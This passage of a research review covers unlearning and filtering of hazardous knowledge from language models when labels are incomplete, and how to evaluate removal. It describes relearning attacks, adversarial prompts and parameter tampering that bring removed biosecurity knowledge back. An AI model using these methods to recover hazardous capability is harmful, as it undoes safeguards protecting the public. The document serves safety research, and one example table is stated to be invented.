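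This result is encouraging for developers whose labeled documents are damaged or incomplete, but it is only weak evidence about documents that are missing entirely, because every article still contributed most of its words, including about 89% of the terms most relevant to biosecurity. The rewritten articles kept about 94% of those terms, so the experiment also doesn't show whether unlearning scientific papers would suppress the same knowledge when someone asks about it in everyday language.

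Lee and colleagues had a related problem applying unlearning to WMDP. With the original harmful and harmless texts, most methods reached a low training loss but did not generalize well to the test questions. They suspect that the model learned to tell the two collections apart by their many irrelevant differences. To fix this, they had a language model turn both collections into questions and answers of the same form. If every labeled document is a scientific paper, the model might likewise learn to fail on scientific prose.

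### Filling the gaps with generated text

Developers can also try to supplement incomplete labeled data with artificial text. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that unlearning should target the underlying information, including paraphrases and logical consequences that may not appear in the training data. Its method generates examples until new ones no longer add diversity. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* uses a language model to write textbook-style passages on the subject to be removed.

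Kim and colleagues get the missing facts from the model itself before trying to remove them. They prompt it for facts about a person, ask follow-up questions about its answers, and discard answers that it doesn't give consistently. Gradient ascent on the remaining facts lowered the probability of the right answers to 0.37, compared with 0.30 using the original data and 0.54 using facts from a simpler prompt for everything the model had learned.

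This approach doesn't depend on labels in the training data, so a developer could use it to find harmful knowledge that the model learned from unlabeled documents. But someone still has to name the subject, and a technique that nobody thinks to ask about may never come up.

### How repair can bring missed knowledge back

Unlearning usually damages general ability, so developers train on retain data during or after it. If they use every document not labeled as harmful, the retain data will include the harmful documents that were missed. In the earlier example, 4,000 of the 992,500 unflagged documents were harmful. If developers repaired the model by training on a random 100,000 of them, about 400 would be harmful.

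Gradient ascent and NPO usually include an ordinary prediction loss on retain data, which retrains the model to predict the harmful documents that labeling missed. RMU's retain loss trains the model to keep its original activations on those documents. Both retain losses therefore help preserve the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove.

The approximation of Kim and colleagues also shows why a small share of harmful text could matter. If a share ρ of the repair text is harmful, one step of repair changes the loss on harmful text by about

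−η · [(1 − ρ) · ⟨g_clean, g_harm⟩ + ρ · ‖g_harm‖²]

The second term always lowers the loss, which restores knowledge. It can be large even when ρ is small, because unlearning often leaves the model with a very high loss on harmful text and therefore a steep gradient. The first term is the effect of harmless text, which can also restore knowledge, as it did in the chess experiments.

A repair run with 400 missed harmful documents might also revive knowledge by accident, much as Deeb and Roger did deliberately by retraining on 628 facts. The effect would be weaker because their retraining data was all relevant facts, while the repair run would mix the harmful documents with about 250 times as many harmless ones. None of these studies measured how much knowledge returns this way.

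One solution is to do without retain data. *SHRED* (2026) trains the model on an altered version of its own predictions for the labeled texts. It targets informative words such as names and leaves ordinary grammar alone. In tests without retain data, the model kept its general ability.

Zhu and colleagues raise the loss on the labeled images and note which images in the retain data the model also gets worse at. They assume these images belong to the same unwanted concept and leave them out when they repair the model on the rest of the retain data. For text, this method would also exclude a lot of harmless biology. It would miss harmful documents that the unlearning hadn't affected, and the repair would then strengthen the knowledge in those documents.

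### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

Lee and colleagues tried to turn suppression into removal with *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the predictions of another (the teacher). In their main experiments, they used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They removed Korean from a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and they removed multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model that could also add and subtract.

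They began with an ideal case, in which the teacher had never seen any Korean. They trained the bilingual model to imitate this teacher until the two models' predictions were almost identical, then fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean. It relearned the language much faster than the teacher learned it. A student that started from random parameters and imitated the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one of them still has hidden knowledge.

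In practice, a developer has no such teacher, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on harmful text, and trained a new student on each unlearned model's predictions. To test durability, they fine-tuned the students on the removed subject for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens for Korean) at ten learning rates and counted only the most successful attack.

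The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained with perfect filtering. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. RMU gave a weaker result in arithmetic, where it left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1% for the equal-probability method.

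### The cost of distillation

Training a new student takes about as many steps as the original pretraining. To save computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged model has the parameters

(1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old parameters). More damage made the removal more durable but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining with perfect filtering, using 60% to 80% of the computation. With α at 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the original training data in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic.

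The method was less convincing on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, but could distill on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data, so they had to limit the damage to an α of 0.25. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. Given that loss, UNDO was not clearly better than other methods. With α at 0.6, the MMLU score never recovered from 25%, the level expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, which is plausible, since 35% of Gemma's training data would be about 700 billion tokens.

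### What distillation does with missing labels

Distillation is promising for developers with few labels because it doesn't require clean text. Lee and colleagues distilled on the original mixture, including all the unlabeled Korean text. Ordinary repair trains the model to predict the word that comes next in the text, so a missed harmful document teaches it the harmful content. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's predictions instead. If the teacher produces nonsense on a harmful document, the student learns nonsense from it, whether or not anyone labeled that document.

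Shallow suppression may therefore be enough, as long as it covers all the harmful text. Unlearning in these experiments used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Half of that pretraining data was Korean, so label recall was below 0.02%. In some cases, the students still came close to the perfect-label baseline.

Korean is an unusually easy case because all Korean documents are recognizably similar. Lee and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels or leave out part of the subject. If unlearning on scientific papers doesn't suppress a technique that appears only in lecture transcripts, the teacher will keep predicting those transcripts well, and the student will learn the technique from the teacher's predictions.

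## How should removal be tested when the labels are incomplete?

To test how well a removal method works when labels are missing, researchers need to start with data whose true labels they know, then hide some of those labels. The result depends heavily on which labels they hide and where the test questions come from, and a careless choice of either can make the worse method look better.

### Sweeping label recall

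Researchers should test each method at many levels of label recall and compare it with a perfect-label baseline. Let s₀ be the untreated model's score on the harmful subject, s* the baseline's score, and s(c) the score after removal with a recall of c. The share of the possible removal that the method achieves is

R(c) = [s₀ − s(c)] / (s₀ − s*)

Suppose the untreated model scores 65%, the baseline 35% and the treated model 38%. The method has lowered the score by 27 of a possible 30 points, or 90%. If the comparison were with guessing, at 25%, the result would be only 27 of 40 points, or 68%, because knowledge that any model picks up from harmless text would count as a failure of the method.

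A useful summary is the lowest recall at which R reaches 90%, similar to one Goel and colleagues suggest for image classifiers. Researchers should still publish the whole curve, because two methods may both need 80% recall to reach that mark, but at 70% recall one may still achieve most of the removal and the other almost none.

The levels of recall should be closer together near 100%. Goel and colleagues used steps of ten percentage points, with three runs at each level. Those steps were small enough to show that retraining fails on poisoned images until recall is about 80%. But filters can lose much of their effect between 100% and 99%, so a test of filtering also needs levels such as 99.9%, 99%, 98% and 95%. The harmful data should be as rare in the test as they would be in practice, because when they are more common, the same recall leaves them as a larger share of the remaining data.

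Real classifiers also flag harmless text. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in their Spanish experiment and mapped the results for each combination. A developer can plot a classifier's error rates at each threshold on such a map and see which threshold suits each method.

### Hiding a whole category

Many tests withhold information only at random. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), for example, randomly splits the questions in WMDP, the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge, using 80% of the questions on each subject for removal and 20% for the final test. A method cannot pass this test by suppressing only the answers it was given, but every subtopic is likely to appear in both groups. The biology questions cover six topics, including virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. Using five topics for removal and testing on the sixth would show whether removal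 extends to a topic with no labels.

Researchers can also leave one writing style unlabeled, for example by labeling scientific papers but no lecture transcripts. They can do the same with a language. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and can even reinforce harmful content in them.

The systematic test should hide as many documents as the random test. Otherwise a difference between the two could come from how many labels are missing instead of which ones. The hidden category also needs its own score, because a good average can conceal a category that the method left intact. Since developers don't know what their labels miss, researchers should hide several categories in turn and report the worst result. That takes many training runs, so it may only be practical with small models.

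### Test questions that the labeler didn't choose

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of the biology articles in an encyclopedia and labels the rest, mostly on biochemistry, as chemistry. A developer removes every article labeled biology from the training data, then tests the model on other articles that the same classifier labels biology. The test contains almost no biochemistry, so the filter looks nearly perfect even though it missed a fifth of the biology articles.

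Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment could have this problem, and so could Rathi and Radford's loss measurements. The questions Rathi and Radford took from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam don't have it.

An independent test has a different drawback, because a poor result may be caused by the labels or by the method. *SHRED* checked whether the texts that researchers usually use to unlearn WMDP contain the knowledge in its questions. It searched those texts for long words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. If a model still answers security questions after unlearning, the texts may not have covered them. An experiment with known labels can distinguish the two explanations, since researchers can supply the missing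 labels and see whether the score falls.

### Choosing settings without the hidden labels

Most removal methods have settings that control their strength. If researchers choose the settings that work best on the hidden harmful data, they give the method information that no developer would have.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of removal. Suppose bad data affect 1% of the images in a validation set. With a weak setting of the removal method, the model gets none of those images right and 92% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 91.1%. With a stronger setting, it gets 90% of the affected images right and 91% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 91.0%. A developer who went by overall accuracy would therefore choose the setting that repairs nothing. The problem is worse with dangerous knowledge. Successful removal doesn't raise accuracy on anything, so a developer using this measure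 would usually leave the model alone.

Goel and colleagues instead average the model's overall accuracy with the share of identified bad images on which its answer has changed. If the stronger setting changes 95% of those answers, it scores 93, while the weak setting scores about 46 if it changes none. Developers can calculate this score without knowing the right answers for the bad images.

A method can get full marks on this score by changing the model's answers only on the identified examples, which is a weakness when labels are incomplete. For language models, a better approach would be to withhold some of the labeled harmful documents from the removal method and choose the settings that work best on the withheld documents. If the labeled documents fall into several categories, the developer can withhold one category at a time. This favors settings whose effect extends beyond the documents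 the method was given, although the withheld categories may still differ from the unlabeled ones.

### Comparing equally capable models

An unlearning method can lower a model's score on harmful knowledge by damaging the whole model. Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They then tried to bring back the removed biology knowledge in 11 ways. Five used specially designed prompts, and six tampered with the model's parameters or internal activations. The table shows five of the unlearning methods.

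| Method | WMDP-Bio | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Conversation test | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 78% | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 76% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 76% | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 68% | 0.84 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 13% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 12% | 0.09 |

Judged only by accuracy after tampering, TAR is by far the best method. But the model it produced could barely hold a conversation. The last column takes this into account:

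unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 25%)

General ability is a weighted average of three test scores, with conversation counting for half. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio and has lost no general ability.

A single score depends on how much weight each test gets, and different developers will accept different amounts of damage. Evaluators learn more by varying the strength of each method and comparing models with the same loss on retain data. Shilov and colleagues did this by plotting loss on the retain data and on the data to be forgotten throughout training.

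Retain data should include subjects close to the harmful one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested the target subject, neighboring subjects and unrelated text separately. In one 8-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered accuracy on the target questions by 48% of its original value, and on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security by 28%. The model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, so a test on general text alone would have missed this damage.

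Comparisons also need to use the same amount of computation for each model. In the Spanish experiment, the filtered model made one pass over the remaining stories, while the masked model also trained on the labeled Spanish ones. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the filtered model trained on only about 40% as many tokens as the masked model. With equal computation, it could have made more passes and would probably have learned more English, but perhaps also more of the missed Spanish. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps.

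### Telling suppressed words from lost knowledge

Loss on harmful text can rise sharply even when a model has lost very little knowledge. Suppose that deleting some parameters makes every Spanish word a thousandth as probable as before. The loss on Spanish rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats per token. But the model still ranks the same Spanish word first, so raising the probability of all Spanish words would restore its ability to predict Spanish.

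Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adding one adjustable number to the logit of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They chose these numbers to minimize

loss on harmful text + 100 × loss on retain data

The large weight on retain data stops the correction from improving Spanish at the expense of English. The correction uses the same numbers in every context, so it can make a Spanish word more likely in general but can't teach the model when to use it. Any loss that remains after the correction is better evidence of missing knowledge.

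Every model in a comparison should get this correction, including filtered ones. Fitting the correction requires both harmful text and retain data, so in an experiment with hidden labels it should be used only for measurement, not as part of the removal method.

Average loss can also be misleading if a few tokens have very high losses while the rest are easy to predict. Shilov and colleagues checked the individual tokens in their biology articles and found that masking had raised the loss broadly. Neither average loss nor token-level loss can detect a model that has learned to produce nonsense only when the subject comes up, as models can after RMU. Detecting this requires trying to bring the knowledge back.

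### The problems with WMDP

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). Models can often guess the answers from the wording of the options. To find such "shortcut" questions in the biology set, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the answer options. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. Removing the shortcut questions leaves 868 biology questions, which O'Brien and colleagues call robust.

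| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 40% | 49% | 35% |
| Two-stage filter in the last part of training | 41% | 57% | 34% |

The keyword filter looks slightly better on the full set and slightly worse on the robust one. With 868 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two, so these results don't show which filter is better. Filtering also considerably lowered scores on the shortcut questions, which suggests that the unfiltered model partly relied on knowledge to answer them. Removing the shortcut questions makes the test cleaner but discards some evidence of filtering's effect.

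In their test without answer options, O'Brien and colleagues adjust each answer's probability for the answer's length. The test has 1,076 questions because they left out 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as a possible answer.

A filtered model could also score badly because it has seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 texts containing multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them hardly changed.

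Some WMDP questions aren't dangerous at all. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 of the computer security questions and judged 20 to be harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. If a model guesses on the other 108 and keeps its original accuracy of 58% on these 20, its score is

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

If it knows all 20 answers, the figure is 37%, so a method that lowers the score to 25% has probably removed some harmless knowledge too.

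Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of what a model writes when users ask open questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well the methods work. Many researchers still use the original multiple-choice questions. *Where, What, and How to Forget* uses them too, but also measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. This can reveal a partial loss of knowledge that doesn't change the model's choice.

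### Running a relearning test

Published relearning tests vary widely in size. O'Brien and colleagues compared 11 studies, including their own. The maximum number of distinct training examples in each study ranged from 2 to 80,000, and the longest run ranged from 8 to 10,000 steps. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, but a method that withstands 16 steps may still fail after 100. Researchers should therefore report the number of examples, tokens and steps, along with the batch size, learning rate and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates).

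The choice of optimizer alone can decide the result of a fine-tuning attack. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one common optimizer recovered nothing from any model and another destroyed every model's general ability, so neither result showed whether removal was robust. To rule out a failed attack, researchers should first confirm that the same fine-tuning restores knowledge in a model known to have kept it. They should also search for the best settings against each model separately, as Rathi and Radford did when they chose the learning rate that restored each model's medical ability in the fewest steps.

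The choice of fine-tuning text also matters. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers and some of the harmful texts. Its method resisted fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles best but remained vulnerable to related papers. None of the methods it tested was robust to fine-tuning attacks.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The model was older than the dataset, so it couldn't have known about these authors. It still got better at other questions from the same set, presumably because the questions shared patterns. If a model had improved this way after unlearning, researchers might have concluded that its old knowledge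 was coming back.

The best control is a perfect-label baseline that gets the same fine-tuning. Only the treated model's advantage over this baseline is evidence of leftover knowledge. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless text can also reveal leftover knowledge, because so little text can't teach the model much biology. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on five harmless texts from the retain data raised an RMU-treated model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%.

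Prompts need the same control. A 100-token adversarial prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of the biology questions. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then used the copy to design a prompt that raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The adversarial prompts that restored WMDP scores in the coreset experiments may also have supplied some of the answers, so those results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem.

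Fine-tuning also gives a cautious estimate of what an attacker might achieve with untried prompts, because it usually brought back more knowledge than the best prompt attack in experiments by Che and colleagues.

Researchers should report a model's accuracy after fine-tuning as well as how much fine-tuning raised it. Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 treated models the same small amount of fine-tuning. The model treated with RMU improved by 27 percentage points on the target questions. Accuracy rose by less than one point for three methods that had barely changed the model, because there was almost nothing to restore. It rose by at most about one point for three others that had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer use what it learned. A small increase can therefore mean that removal worked, that it never happened or that the model is broken.

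Even among working models, increases are hard to compare when the models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) solved this by saving each model after every pass of unlearning and attacking all the saved versions. It then compared versions with almost the same accuracy on the harmful subject and a similar loss on Wikipedia text.

A model with a low starting score can still relearn quickly, as Marosi and Antal found in their chess models. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Researchers should therefore plot capability against the number of fine-tuning tokens and report how many tokens the model needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

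To measure how much missing labels add to the risk, researchers can apply the same method with complete and incomplete labels and compare how many training tokens each model needs to relearn the knowledge. If a whole category was unlabeled, they can fine-tune the model on the labeled categories and test it on the unlabeled one. Much faster recovery there than in the baseline would suggest that the model had learned the unlabeled material but was not using it.

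### How the ranking of two methods can reverse

Suppose a corpus contains 6,000 harmful scientific papers and 4,000 harmful lecture transcripts, and labels cover 6,000 of these 10,000 documents. Method A confines the knowledge to removable parameters, so unlabeled documents do little damage if they resemble labeled ones. Method B deletes the labeled documents and everything a crude topic filter assigns to microbiology, whatever its format. Both methods are tuned to the same loss on retain data and use the same amount of computation.

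Half of the test questions cover knowledge found only in the papers, and the other half cover knowledge found only in the transcripts. On each half, an untreated model scores 65% and the perfect-label baseline scores 30%. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Missing labels | Method | Papers | Transcripts | Average | Share of possible removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 random documents | A | 33% | 34% | 33.5% | 90% |
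| 4,000 random documents | B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 71% |
| All 4,000 transcripts | A | 30% | 62% | 46% | 54% |
| All 4,000 transcripts | B | 33% | 46% | 39.5% | 73% |

Label recall is 60% in every row. Method A is clearly better when the missing labels are random. But when they are all on transcripts, the labeled papers do little to help method A confine knowledge from the transcripts, and the model scores almost as well on that material as an untreated model. Method B is cruder, but it depends less on which documents have labels.

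If the classifier that labeled only papers had also been used to choose the test questions, all the questions would be about papers. Method A would then look better, with a score of 30% against method B's 33% (lower is better), and the test would miss method A's 62% on transcripts. A developer choosing between the two methods could read a random sample of the unlabeled documents. If most of the harmful ones were transcripts, method B would be better.
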